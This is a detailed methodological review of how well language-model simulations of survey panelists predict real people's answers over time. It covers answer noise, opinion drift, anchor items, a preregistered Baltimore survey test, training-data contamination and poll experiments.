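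Most panels collect only the first answer, which practice and boredom haven't yet affected. Keswani and colleagues found that people with stable answers relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. The choices alone don't show whether these people were getting tired, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier judgments, or working out what they really cared about, in which case the later ones are better.

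Averaging over sessions removes much of the noise while still showing that Ben is torn. A prediction of 60% "years" and 40% "children" describes him better than either answer alone. However, an even split could mean that he sees strong reasons on both sides, is indifferent or has no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting answers that don't reflect an opinion, whereas Boerstler and colleagues point out that indifference can be part of a consistent way of deciding.

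Averages are also misleading if Ben has changed his mind. In the second history, a child counts for 2.7 years on average, which implies he would choose "children" on the first pair and "years" on the second. He gave that combination of answers in only one of the five sessions, and it isn't his view now.

A developer has good reason to prefer a person's latest answer after a real change of mind, because this respects their right to change it. But if the person's answers vary only by noise, the latest is no more representative than the earlier ones. If Ben chooses "years" 60% of the time, his latest answer will be the less typical one 40% of the time.

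Reflection does more than remove noise, which complicates the view some hold that the answer Ben would give after careful reflection matters more than any of these. In research by Ng, Luke and Gawronski, described in PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, thinking about reasons made people's judgments more sensitive to moral norms. The researchers didn't control which reasons people thought about, so a different way of prompting reflection might have had a different effect. Waiting a week won't by itself produce reflective answers, since few of the switches in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study came from people who said they had reconsidered.

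The best target for a developer who wants to know what a standing panel would say is probably the average over a few sessions held close together and near the time of use. If people's weights have clearly shifted, older sessions should count for less. A model that predicts Ben's ten-second answers well may still be wrong about what he would say after an hour's thought, so a developer who wants considered judgments has to collect them from real people under a stated procedure and test the model against them.

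## Dutch panel members after a cutoff date and the drift of opinion

A developer who builds simulated panelists this year will probably still be using them next year, when some of the real panelists will have changed their minds. To test how much this matters, researchers need people who have answered questions over several years. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used the LISS panel, which surveys the same Dutch households repeatedly. They built simulations from panel members' answers before 2023 and compared the predictions with the same people's answers in 2023 and 2024.

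The simulations matched people's later answers only slightly more often than a model given no information about them. The later questions also differed from the earlier ones, so the study can't show how much of the error came from people changing their opinions.

### Answers before 2023, questions after

LISS has two kinds of questionnaire. Core studies are repeated over the years and cover subjects such as religion, politics, health, family and personality. Single-wave studies ask about a topical subject once. Jia and colleagues had a model predict people's answers to each kind from their answers to the other. In the core task, it predicted a person's 2023 core answers from their single-wave answers before 2023. In the single-wave task, it predicted a person's answers to single-wave studies in 2023 and 2024 from their most recent core answers.

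Each task had 500 people, whose mix of ages, genders and household types matched that of the eligible panel members. Within each group, the researchers chose those who had answered the most questions, so simulations of less diligent members might do worse.

They compared four ways of building a simulation. The simplest gave the model 34 background facts, such as age, income bracket and household composition. The second added a profile of up to 1,500 words, which GPT-5.4 wrote from the person's old answers to describe their values, reasoning and habits. The other two also included up to 20 of the old answers themselves, chosen for their similarity to the new questions in either wording or meaning. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 made the predictions.

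These are the results for the core task, with the range across the three models. Only GPT-5.4 made predictions without personal information.

| What the model knew about the person | Match rate | F1 | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.478 | 0.306 | 0.530 |
| Background facts | 0.486–0.515 | 0.367–0.402 | 0.365–0.409 |
| Background and profile | 0.497–0.528 | 0.399–0.423 | 0.338–0.370 |
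| Also old answers with similar wording | 0.510–0.536 | 0.412–0.444 | 0.305–0.345 |
| Also old answers with similar meaning | 0.510–0.534 | 0.415–0.444 | 0.301–0.338 |

The match rate is exact-match accuracy, averaged over people. F1 is a score for each question that penalizes a model for ignoring the less common answers. For a single answer such as "yes", it combines the share of "yes" predictions that are right (precision) with the share of people answering "yes" whom the model identifies (recall):

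F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The question's score is the average F1 over its possible answers, weighted by how many people gave each. If 60 of 100 people answer "yes" and the model predicts "yes" for everyone, the match rate is 0.60. The F1 for "yes" is 2 × 0.6 × 1 / 1.6 = 0.75 and the F1 for "no" is 0, so the question's score is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

With GPT-5.4 throughout, personal information raised the match rate from 0.478 to 0.531 at best, and the background facts alone produced more than half of that gain. F1 and the distance between distributions improved more. We should expect some of this from any simulation that gives different people different answers, since a model with no personal information tends to repeat the same answers.

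The single-wave task is closer to what a developer needs, because a new AI-conduct case resembles a topical one-off question more than a standard question about religion or family. On this task, a profile and background facts raised GPT-5.4's match rate by one percentage point, from 0.445 to 0.455, and adding old answers didn't raise it further. Gemini had the highest match rate, at 0.467.

Jia and colleagues did not compare the simulations with the most common human answer. They argue that nobody would have that answer in real use, which is fair for questions asked in only one wave. But the core studies repeat, so the researchers could have used the most common answer from an earlier year. They could also have predicted that each person would repeat their own earlier answer, which would have been the most informative baseline.

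### Which questions and people were hardest

The simulations did worst on questions that divided people and on people who gave unusual answers. Gemini's F1 on the single-wave task was about 0.75 for the least divisive questions and the most conventional fifth of people, and it fell as questions became more divisive or people less conventional. This is partly true by definition, because any model that leans toward common answers will be wrong about people who give rare ones. It is still a problem for developers, who most need a panel when a case is divisive.

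Accuracy in the core task also varied by subject. The predicted distributions were closest to the real ones for family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity. They were furthest off for social integration and leisure, and for personality.

The simulations also failed to show which panel members resemble each other. The researchers grouped the panel members by their real answers and the simulations by their predicted answers, then compared the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. In the core task, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and method scored between 0 and 0.011. The other scored 0.133 with a standard error of 0.068, but one such result among twelve is not surprising. A developer therefore couldn't rely on such simulations to find groups of panelists who object to the same things.

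### Separating drift from new questions

Jia and colleagues suggest that politics, values and religion were easier to predict because people's views on them tend to be stable and because their earlier answers covered related topics. Either could be true. The model's information was older than the answers it had to predict and came from different questions, so the results don't separate errors caused by changes in opinion from errors caused by the difference in questions.

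To vary only the time, Ziems and colleagues used a US study that interviewed the same people six times between 1986 and 2019. They asked language models to predict the 2019 answers from earlier ones, including earlier answers to the same questions. The best model was right 65% of the time. The researchers estimate that another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computing power, though they tested only open models without chat training. Here too there is no baseline that repeats each person's previous answer, so the errors in the other 35% could come from real changes in opinion, noise, or the model's poor use of the information it had.

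A better design repeats old cases and asks new ones in the same wave. The panel first judges a set of cases, and the researchers hide the answers to some of them from the model. The same people judge the hidden cases again a month later and a year later, and in the last session they also judge new cases. The model stays the same throughout. With invented error rates, the result might look like this:

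| | First session | A month later | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cases with hidden answers | 25% | 27% | 30% |
| New cases | | | 38% |

The model's information came from the first session, so it fits the answers from that session a little too well. This, rather than drift, explains the 2 extra points after a month, and Park and colleagues' best simulations lost about as much in two weeks. The next 3 points come from a year's drift, and the remaining 8 come from the difference between old and new cases. A study like the Dutch one would produce only the 38% figure.

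New cases might be harder, for instance because more of them are close calls. The researchers should therefore also measure, for both sets of cases, how often the most common answer matches people's answers and how often people give the same answer when asked again.

Even in this design, the simulation's error understates how many people changed. Take cases with two possible answers, and suppose that a share *c* of people have switched for good. Where the simulation used to be right about them it is now wrong, and where it was wrong it is now right. If it was right about a share *a* of them,

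increase in error = *c* × *a* − *c* × (1 − *a*) = *c* × (2*a* − 1).

With *a* = 73%, a 3-point increase in error means that 3 / 0.46 = 6.5% of people switched. With *a* = 50%, the error wouldn't increase however many people switched, so a poor simulation can seem never to go out of date.

### Frozen and unstable simulations

Over time, a simulation can go wrong by giving the same answers after people have changed their minds, or by changing its answers when people haven't changed theirs.

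In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models, the newest from the GPT-4o generation, to predict the results of an annual survey of computer security staff for eight years between 2017 and 2025. When they ran a model again for the same year, it gave nearly the same percentages. But the predicted percentages also stayed largely the same from one year to the next, while the actual percentages changed. The models did no better on surveys from before the end of their training data than on later ones.

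The main evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The gap between predicted and real results was large and roughly constant over the years, but a model that followed every change and was always off by the same amount would also produce that pattern. So would a model too inaccurate for drift to affect its score. Plotting the predicted and real percentages for each question over time would have been more convincing.

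*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) reports the opposite failure, in which simulated people switched sides more often than real people did. In a US survey, people answered 14 policy questions on a seven-point scale, and most answered them again ten days later. They crossed the midpoint of the scale in 8.1% of cases. The researchers then drew two answers from each simulated person, using the language model Qwen3.8-27B and seven existing methods, most of which start from a description of the person's demographics and politics. The simulated people crossed the midpoint in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases.

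Nothing happened to the simulated people between the two answers, so all of their change is noise. The human figure includes some real change over ten days, so the gap in noise alone is even larger. A simulated person can produce such numbers without being very erratic. If it takes its usual side 90% of the time, two of its answers will be on different sides 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

False changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out, so the overall result of an unstable simulation may hardly change, but claims about individual panelists become unreliable. A developer who ran the simulated panel before and after an incident might wrongly conclude that the incident had caused one in six panelists to switch sides.

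Some of the instability comes from attempts to stop simulated people from following their party too closely. Their opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Researchers often respond by making the answers more random, which weakens the correlations but also makes each simulated person less consistent. Bang and colleagues found that making the answers steady again strengthens the correlations. In simulations based only on demographics and politics, this raised consistency from 52% to 94% of the human level, but it also raised the correlations between unrelated issues from 1.2 to 1.7 times the human level.

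Their own solution gives each simulated person lasting departures from the party line, such as being more conservative on taxes than most fellow Democrats. These simulated people crossed the midpoint in 7.4% of cases. The departures make the simulated public more realistic, but they are drawn at random and so provide no information about Ben. A simulated panelist's departures would have to come from the real person's record.

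Whether a simulation is too steady or too erratic also depends on the model. With Gemma-4-26B-A4B in place of Qwen, all but one of the methods produced answers that crossed the midpoint less often than people's did, and the researchers' own method did so in only 0.4% of cases. This steadiness doesn't hurt predictions of Ben's next answer, since a model does best by always choosing his most likely one, but it would make estimates of how many people will change their answers badly wrong.

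### How far opinion on AI has moved

A simulated panel goes out of date faster when opinions change faster. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults about AI in February 2026 and repeated several questions from earlier years. The table shows three of these questions and the total variation distance between the two sets of answers to each, calculated from the published percentages.

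| | August 2024 | February 2026 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard a lot about AI chatbots | 28% | 44% | 0.16 |
| Have no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 21% | 26% | 0.06 |
| Have no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 20% | 21% | 0.03 |

Over the same 18 months, familiarity with chatbots changed a lot, distrust of the government grew a little, and confidence in companies hardly moved. Chance and rounding could explain much of the small change in confidence. Awareness of AI in general had been rising for longer. The share of adults who had heard a lot about it rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025.

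Park and colleagues' study allows a rough comparison with older topics. Their participants' answers were 0.07 away from those of the 2022 General Social Survey, conducted at most about two years earlier. Part of that distance comes from differences between the samples, so the drift was probably smaller. Attitudes to the institutions behind AI therefore don't seem to have moved much faster than attitudes to long-standing subjects, although two questions are very little evidence. The Baltimore survey in the next section allows a similar comparison between consecutive years.

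These distances also limit how accurate a frozen simulation can be. If the population is the same and the answer shares differ by 0.06, at least 6% of people must have changed their answer. A simulation that matched everyone perfectly in August 2024 would have been wrong about at least 6% of people by February 2026. The true figure is probably much higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

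For the overall result, however, 0.06 is smaller than the error of 0.11 that Park and colleagues' best Claude simulations had even with fresh data. If judgments of AI conduct changed as slowly as confidence in the government, an 18-month-old panel would add less error than the simulation already had.

Judgments of whether an AI system acted acceptably may well change faster than answers to the survey's trend questions, which cover only awareness, use and trust. When Pew Research Center asked what kind of AI first comes to mind, 29% of people named chatbots and fewer than 0.5% named AI agents. Someone who has never encountered an agent may judge the case of the couple's savings differently after using one for a few months. Judgments of the hidden debt case are probably more settled, because it involves an ordinary chatbot and a familiar question about marriage.

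### Anchor items

A developer can use anchor items to measure how fast judgments move. These are a small set of cases that the panel judges again in every wave, with identical wording. Because the cases stay the same, a difference between waves beyond the usual noise means that the people have changed.

As with the kidney-allocation judgments, some answers will differ between any two sessions through noise alone, so the panel should judge the anchors twice within a few weeks at the start. Suppose that the two answers then differ 15% of the time, and that after a year they differ 20% of the time. If *r* is the short-term rate and a share *c* of answers has changed for good,

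later rate = (1 − *c*) × *r* + *c* × (1 − *r*) = *r* + *c* × (1 − 2*r*).

This assumes that each question has two possible answers and that people waver as much after changing their minds as before. Here, *c* = (0.20 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.30) = 7%. If the simulation got 75% of these answers right, the earlier formula gives a loss of accuracy of 0.07 × 0.5 = 3.5 points. That may be acceptable if the simulation beats always guessing the most common answer by 15 points, but not if the margin is 4 points. The developer should set the acceptable loss in advance.

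One anchor case is rarely enough. With 500 people, the standard error of the difference between 15% and 20% is about 2.4 points for one case and 0.8 for ten, assuming independent answers. The real uncertainty with ten is somewhat larger because answers from the same person aren't fully independent.

Anchors also show what kind of update the panel needs. In this invented example, three people rate how acceptable it is for an AI agent to move the savings, on a scale from 0 to 100:

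| | First wave | Later, if everyone shifts | Later, if people change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| Ben | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Chloe | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Average | 50 | 40 | 40 |

The average falls by 10 either way. If everyone has shifted by the same amount, the developer can subtract 10 from the simulations' predictions and keep using the old records, at least for similar cases. If the panelists' order has changed, subtracting 10 corrects the average but leaves the prediction for Ben 30 points too low, and only new answers from the panelists will help.

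The anchors have to cover each kind of case the developer uses the simulations for, since stable judgments about deception don't show that judgments about agents are stable. It makes sense to choose more anchors from subjects where people's experience is changing quickly.

The Pew Research Center survey shows how a change in wording can obscure a trend. Until 2025, its question about how much people had heard about AI began with a short explanation of AI, which the 2026 version left out. The share who had heard a lot went from 47% to 48%, but nobody can tell whether awareness had leveled off or the new wording hid a further rise. A developer who has to reword an anchor can measure the effect of the wording directly by showing the old version to a random half of the panel and the new version to the other half for one wave.

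The other problem is that people may interpret the same wording differently over time. The share of people who thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day was 28% in December 2022, 22% in February 2024 and 36% in February 2026. Actual contact with AI probably did not fall between 2022 and 2024. Perhaps the arrival of ChatGPT changed what people counted as AI. Anchors that describe exactly what a system did are less exposed to this problem than questions about "AI" in general.

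Anchors can also reveal false change in the simulation. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found that answers differed substantially between successive model versions and between forms of the same prompt. It also describes an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the option listed first 63% of the time, but only 54% when symbols replaced the letters labeling the options. A developer who switches to a new model or tidies up the prompt could easily mistake the effect for a change in public opinion. To check, the developer can run the anchors through the old and new versions with the same panelist records. This requires no new human answers, and any difference beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the simulation.

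## Predictions registered before a Baltimore survey

Many tests so far used public surveys whose results may have been in the models' training data. A model can do well on such a test by predicting people's answers or by recalling them, and recall doesn't help with an AI-conduct case that nobody has judged. Bafna and colleagues ruled out recall of the results by registering GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 questions before a Baltimore survey asked them. The predictions put the questions in roughly the right order, but they were often badly wrong about how people's answers were spread, and the study couldn't check them against any individual's answers.

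### Why tests on old surveys can't rule out recall

Contamination is easiest to prove when a model reproduces a text word for word. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills introduced in the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them exactly. When they told it to ignore everything that happened after the bill's introduction, it still completed 330. With news headlines, a similar instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73, so researchers can't remove contamination by telling the model to ignore later information.

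But a model whose training data included a question may not reproduce the result. GPT-4o correctly predicted whether the House would pass a bill 91.2% of the time. Because only 7.4% of the bills passed, predicting failure every time would have been right 92.6% of the time.

Recall of survey results is harder to detect, because a model may remember roughly what people said but not the exact figures. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports a test in which models were given a survey's name and asked for its published results. When the models could answer "unknown", they did so all 180 times. When they had to give their best recollection, two models had average errors of 7.11 and 7.27 points, compared with 7.65 and 8.84 when the prompt didn't name the survey. They may have started from a half-remembered figure and adjusted it,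 but they weren't copying a table, since naming the survey made some estimates worse.

Researchers can also test a model on results published after its training data end. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), which covers 70 survey experiments in the United States. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, and the correlations remained high for studies not published or posted by the model's cutoff date. This is good evidence, but it relies on the developer's stated cutoff, and Ludwig and colleagues warn that companies may keep training closed models after release. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* uses a variant of this test that compares model versions from before and after a study's publication, but the newer version may also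 be better for other reasons.

Contamination biases a test if the tested items are more likely to be in the training data than the items the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. A random sample of old General Social Survey questions therefore gives a fair estimate of how well the model does on such questions, even if it has seen them all. But the same sample can overstate how well the model will do on next year's AI-conduct cases, which the model can't have seen.

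A prospective test rules out such recall, and registering the predictions also prevents researchers from trying different prompts until one fits the answers.

### From 2025 answers to 2026 questions

The Baltimore Area Survey questions a new sample of adults in Baltimore City and Baltimore County every year. The study had four steps:

1. In 2025, 1,271 residents answered the survey.
2. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each resident's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions, and asked it to answer the 2026 questions as that person.
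3. On 8 July 2026, they registered the predictions, the planned tests and the thresholds for success.
4. The survey then put the questions to 1,161 residents.

For each question, Bafna and colleagues predicted the average answer, the variance (how much answers differ) and the differences between certain groups. Averages run from 0 at one end of the question's scale to 1 at the other. On satisfaction with local businesses, for example, the simulated and real residents both averaged 0.55. The variance was 0.03 among simulated residents and 0.07 among real ones. Simulated city residents were 0.65 standard deviations less satisfied than simulated county residents, while the real difference was 0.48.

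The main measure is the rank correlation, which compares the order of the questions in the predictions with their order in the real results. Five of the 22 questions show how it works:

| Question | Predicted average | Real average | Predicted rank | Real rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of deportation | 0.02 | 0.16 | 1 | 2 |
| Vacant lots as a problem | 0.16 | 0.13 | 2 | 1 |
| Satisfaction with local businesses | 0.55 | 0.55 | 3 | 4 |
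| Difficulty of finding an equivalent home | 0.59 | 0.40 | 4 | 3 |
| How rarely people cycle | 1.00 | 0.95 | 5 | 5 |

If *d* is the difference between a question's two ranks and *n* is the number of questions,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.8.

The prediction for finding a home was off by 0.19, but this moved the question by only one place.

These are the results for all the questions. (The group differences leave out cycling, because every simulated resident answered "never".)

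| What the questions are ranked by | Predictions and people | One half of the people and the other | Limit for a perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Variance | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| City compared with county | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Black compared with White | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Conservative compared with liberal | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Full-time employed compared with unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

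The predictions passed the registered thresholds for everything except variance and ideology. Half of the predicted averages were within about 0.06 of the real ones.

Because of a coding error, the registered figures left out some valid simulated answers to four questions. The table uses corrected figures. As registered, the correlation was 0.62 for average answers and 0.36 for ideology, and employment missed its threshold with 0.43. The correction used the simulated answers stored before the survey and no data from 2026, so the test was still prospective. Anyone who registers predictions should store the individual answers as well as the summary figures, so that others can check such a correction.

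Two baselines were much worse at predicting average answers. Using the 2025 result for the question with the most similar wording gave a correlation of 0.22, and using the average result for 2025 questions on the same broad subject gave 0.19. However, the first baseline matched a question about walking with one about attending religious services, so it wasn't hard to beat. A more informative comparison would have been to ask GPT-4.1 how Baltimore residents in general would answer. Without it, we can't tell how much the 1,271 records contributed to the 0.71, and the Columbia twins give reason to suspect they contributed little.

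### The ceiling for a group result

The ceiling on accuracy in predicting individuals depends on how much each person wavers, and recruiting more people doesn't raise it. In a group result, wavering mostly averages out, and the remaining chance variation in who took part and how they answered that day shrinks as the sample grows. If everyone decided the hidden-debt case by tossing a coin between "help" and "decline", no model could expect to predict individuals correctly more than half the time. But a prediction that 50% would choose "help" would typically be within 1.5 points of the result in a sample of 1,161.

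To measure this kind of noise, Bafna and colleagues randomly split the 2026 respondents in half, computed every result in each half, and correlated the two sets of results across the questions. They repeated this 1,000 times. The table's third column gives the resulting split-half correlation, *r*.

Because half a sample is noisier than a whole one, the first step is to estimate the reliability of the full sample:

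reliability of the full sample = 2*r* / (1 + *r*).

As with the retest correlations, the limit for a perfect prediction, in the table's last column, is the square root of the reliability.

For employment, the reliability is 1.10 / 1.55 = 0.71 and the limit is √0.71 = 0.84. (Both formulas are only approximate for rank correlations.)

Bafna and colleagues use the split-half correlation itself as the ceiling, and conclude that the model came close to it for city and county and for employment. This makes the employment result look better than it is. Only 51 respondents were unemployed, so each half contained about 25 of them, and it is easy to match the agreement between two such small groups. The limit for a perfect prediction was 0.84, and the model reached 0.57.

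Noise has almost no effect on the average answers, so nearly all of the gap between 0.71 and 1 is the model's error. Noise accounts for much of the shortfall on ideological differences, because conservatives and liberals differed by only 0.15 standard deviations on the average question. But even with that noise, a perfect prediction could have reached about 0.72, and in an earlier pilot the model got the direction of the ideological difference right on only 12 of 32 questions.

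### Group differences in the right direction but the wrong size

City residents are worse off than county residents on many of the subjects covered, so they give higher answers to questions about problems and lower answers to questions about satisfaction. A model that applies this pattern will get the direction of most differences right, which is enough for a high correlation. The 0.88 for city and county therefore doesn't show that the model predicted which questions divide the two most.

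When the researchers ranked the questions by the size of the difference between groups, ignoring its direction, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.48 for city and county, from 0.68 to −0.05 for race and from 0.57 to 0.07 for employment. The simulations also exaggerated some differences. In the simulations, full-time workers trusted Johns Hopkins University 0.80 standard deviations more than the unemployed did, but the real difference was 0.02. A developer who wants to know which AI-conduct cases will divide two groups needs the size of the difference, so these predictions would have been of little use, except to some extent for city and county.

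### Answers that were too similar and too well informed

The simulated residents agreed with each other too much, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10 for people. For instance, 85% of them said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of people. The predicted and real distributions differed by more than chance would explain on 20 of the 22 questions. With samples this large, a gap of about 6 percentage points is enough to fail that test, so the count alone doesn't show that the errors were large.

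Fine-tuning on 85 earlier respondents raised the average variance to 0.09. It also raised the rank correlation for variance from 0.31 to 0.43 or 0.44, depending on the survey year, but did not improve the ranking of average answers.

The simulated residents were also too well informed. When the survey asked which of 11 neighborhoods people knew nothing about, 56% of real residents chose Homeland, compared with 4% of simulated ones. The model's ranking of the neighborhoods by how many people would seriously consider living there had a correlation of 0.90 with the survey results, but its ranking by how many people knew nothing about them was worse than chance, at −0.36.

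Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) reports the same problem in a national survey. On 13 factual questions, real people answered correctly about half the time and simulated people about 80% of the time. On opinion questions that offered "not sure" as an answer, 16% of real people chose it, compared with 4% of simulated people, although their instructions said it was realistic not to know about certain topics.

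AI-conduct cases are likely to have this problem too. Someone who has never heard of AI agents may not know what to think about one that moves a couple's savings, but a simulation of that person will probably give a definite verdict. Real panelists should therefore have a "not sure" option, and testers should check separately whether the simulations choose it as often as people do.

### Questions that were new to different degrees

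Registration rules out recall of the 2026 answers, but the model could still have seen answers to the same questions from earlier years. Only nine of the 22 questions were completely new, meaning no earlier wave had used the question or its answer scale. Three had appeared before with a different scale, and the other ten were part of the 2024 survey.

If the model had relied on remembering the 2024 results, it should have done best on those ten questions. But when Bafna and colleagues left them out, the correlation for average answers rose from 0.71 to 0.80. The published averages allow a more detailed comparison:

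| History of the question | Number | Average error of the predicted average |
|---|---|---|
| Completely new | 9 | 0.05 |
| Asked before with a different scale | 3 | 0.09 |
| Asked in 2024 | 10 | 0.17 |

The content of a question seems to have mattered more than whether an earlier survey had asked it, so the results don't show that new questions are easier. The ten older questions include how many neighbors people know by name, where they would like to live in three years and how often they walk, and the answers depend on a person's street and plans.

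The nine completely new questions also differed in how new their content was. They cover only four subjects, because four are about local businesses and three follow up on a question about opening windows. Each simulated resident's record already contained that window question and one about trust in local government, which resembles the new question about trust in Johns Hopkins University.

That window question, which asks whether people had opened a window in the past 24 hours, is also one of the ten from 2024, and the record already contained each person's earlier answer. Every simulated resident repeated the person's 2025 answer, which gave 64% "yes", but in 2026 only 38% of people said yes, perhaps because of the weather. Copying worked much better for six questions about transportation problems, where the averages changed by at most 0.03 between the years. The researchers had kept those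 six out of the main test, and including them would have raised the correlation from 0.71 to 0.86. Near-duplicate cases can cause this kind of leakage even when the predictions are registered.

Testing only on old data would have made the predictions look more accurate, especially for variance. In the pilot, which used 32 questions from the 2024 survey, the correlation for average answers was 0.76, only slightly higher than in the prospective test. For variance, the correlation was 0.52 in the pilot and 0.31 in the prospective test. Selection may explain part of the drop, because the researchers chose GPT-4.1 after comparing seven models on the pilot questions.

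### How much residents' answers changed in a year

The simulations used answers that were a year old, so opinion drift could explain some of their errors. To check this, Bafna and colleagues compared answers to 44 other questions that the survey asked in both years. The correlation between the two years was 0.98 for average answers and 0.89 for variance, even though different people took part. Reusing the earlier year's results would therefore have ranked these questions far better than the model ranked the new ones.

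A ranking can stay the same while all the answers shift, so the size of the changes matters too. Residents worried less about money in 2026, and average worry about affording food fell from 0.35 to 0.23. The largest changes on the 44 questions were between about 0.10 and 0.13, while the model's predictions for the 22 questions were off by 0.11 on average. So on most questions, a year's drift was probably smaller than the model's error.

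This makes drift an unlikely explanation for most of the errors, but drift could still explain errors on particular questions. The 44 repeated questions were different from the 22 in the test, and the window question shows that some answers can change a lot within a year.

### A small test of group results

With only 22 questions, the correlation of 0.71 for average answers has a wide 95% interval, from 0.34 to 0.90. All the questions come from a survey of one metropolitan area, and all the predictions come from GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simulations also ranked questions about behavior and experiences more accurately than questions about attitudes and perceptions (0.85 against 0.63), and AI-conduct cases are closer to the second kind.

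The variety of the questions may also have made ranking easier. Someone who knows little about Baltimore could guess that answers about cycling will be near one end of the scale and answers about fear of deportation near the other. The correlation was only 0.43 among the seven questions about neighborhoods and 0.40 among the four about housing. A set of AI-conduct cases that are all moderately acceptable could be at least as hard to rank.

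The study's most important limit as a test of simulated panelists is that the 2026 survey questioned a new sample. The researchers simulated the people who answered in 2025 but never asked those people the new questions. If two simulated residents with the same jurisdiction, race, ideology, employment status and survey weight had swapped all their answers, every result in the study would have stayed the same.

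The study therefore supports using simulations to estimate which new questions will get high or low answers on average, at least on everyday local matters. It provides no evidence that the simulation of a particular resident predicts that resident's answers. To test that, researchers would have to register a prediction for each person and then ask the same people the new questions, as the Columbia group did when it invited its participants back.

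## Common poll questions, new questions and reworded moral scenarios

The Baltimore test ruled out recall of the results, but recall is only one reason a simulation might do better on familiar questions than on new ones. The survey firm Verasight built a simulated public that came within about 2 points of real people on presidential approval but was up to 12.8 points off on other questions. In psychology, language models matched people's moral ratings almost perfectly until researchers changed a few words in each scenario. A later study with clearer scenarios found a much smaller problem.

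### Presidential approval and less common poll questions

*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes four experiments at Verasight. The firm sells surveys of real people, so it would benefit if simulations failed, although the researchers say they tried to build the strongest simulations they could.

The fourth experiment used 1,000 artificial adults, not simulations of particular panelists. Each began as an anonymous census record. Morris and colleagues used data from about 15,000 survey respondents to estimate each person's likely party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and news habits. GPT-5.4 received each profile and gave a probability for each possible answer to 16 questions.

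For each question, the researchers report the difference between the predicted and real shares, averaged over the possible answers. This makes questions with many options look easier, because each option has a smaller share. The table therefore also gives the total variation distance, assuming the average covers every option, including "don't know":

distance = ½ × number of options × average error.

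| Question | Options | Average error (points) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress they would vote for | 3 | 1.8 | 0.03 |
| Approval of President Trump | 3 | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| How likely they are to vote | 5 | 4.3 | 0.11 |
| Whether the military operation in Iran is a good use of money | 3 | 4.6 | 0.07 |
| Direction of the country | 4 | 7.8 | 0.16 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 | 0.13 |
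| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 0.14 |
| Whether they would consider a new party's candidate | 5 | 10.1 | 0.25 |
| Tax cuts or social spending | 4 | 11.0 | 0.22 |
| How much they have heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 0.32 |

The average error over all 16 questions was 6.6 points. On the first two, the simulation was about as close as another real poll of 1,000 people would be.

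Pollsters have published thousands of results on presidential approval, so GPT-5.4 could have learned roughly what the answer should be. The profiles also contained party, ideology and past vote. According to Morris and colleagues, these explain over 95% of the variation in answers to the first two questions. A simple table of how each party's supporters usually answer might have done about as well.

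Newness alone doesn't explain the errors. The Iran question was about a recent event but had a fairly small error, probably because opinions on it follow party lines. Pollsters have asked about deportation and DC statehood for years, yet the errors on those questions were about twice as large. This fits the Baltimore survey, where completely new questions were no harder than old ones.

The prompt may also have caused some of the errors. The researchers told GPT-5.4 that many Americans had never considered DC statehood, budget trade-offs, third-party reform or deportation policy, and that 18% to 35% of answers to such questions should be "don't know". Four of the five largest errors were on these subjects. If fewer real people chose "don't know", the prompt made the simulation less accurate on the questions that seem to show its limits.

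Verasight's earlier experiments did simulate individual respondents. In the first, the model's estimate of overall presidential approval was off by about 4 points, but it misclassified about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump as approving of him. On a new question about whether to limit local zoning rules to allow more homes, the model picked the wrong answer as the more popular one.

In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) added people's voting records and views on tariffs to a simulation. The version that came closest on the congressional vote, within 1 point, was the least accurate on presidential approval. With all the added information, the error was 11.3 points on a question about whether to deport undocumented immigrants or give them legal status. Tuning a simulation on one familiar question may therefore make it less accurate on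 another.

The third experiment covered 52 questions, many on non-political subjects such as health care, education and technology. The average error across 305 possible answers was 14.5 points, which corresponds to an average distance of 0.43. That is worse than the fourth experiment's result on Venezuela.

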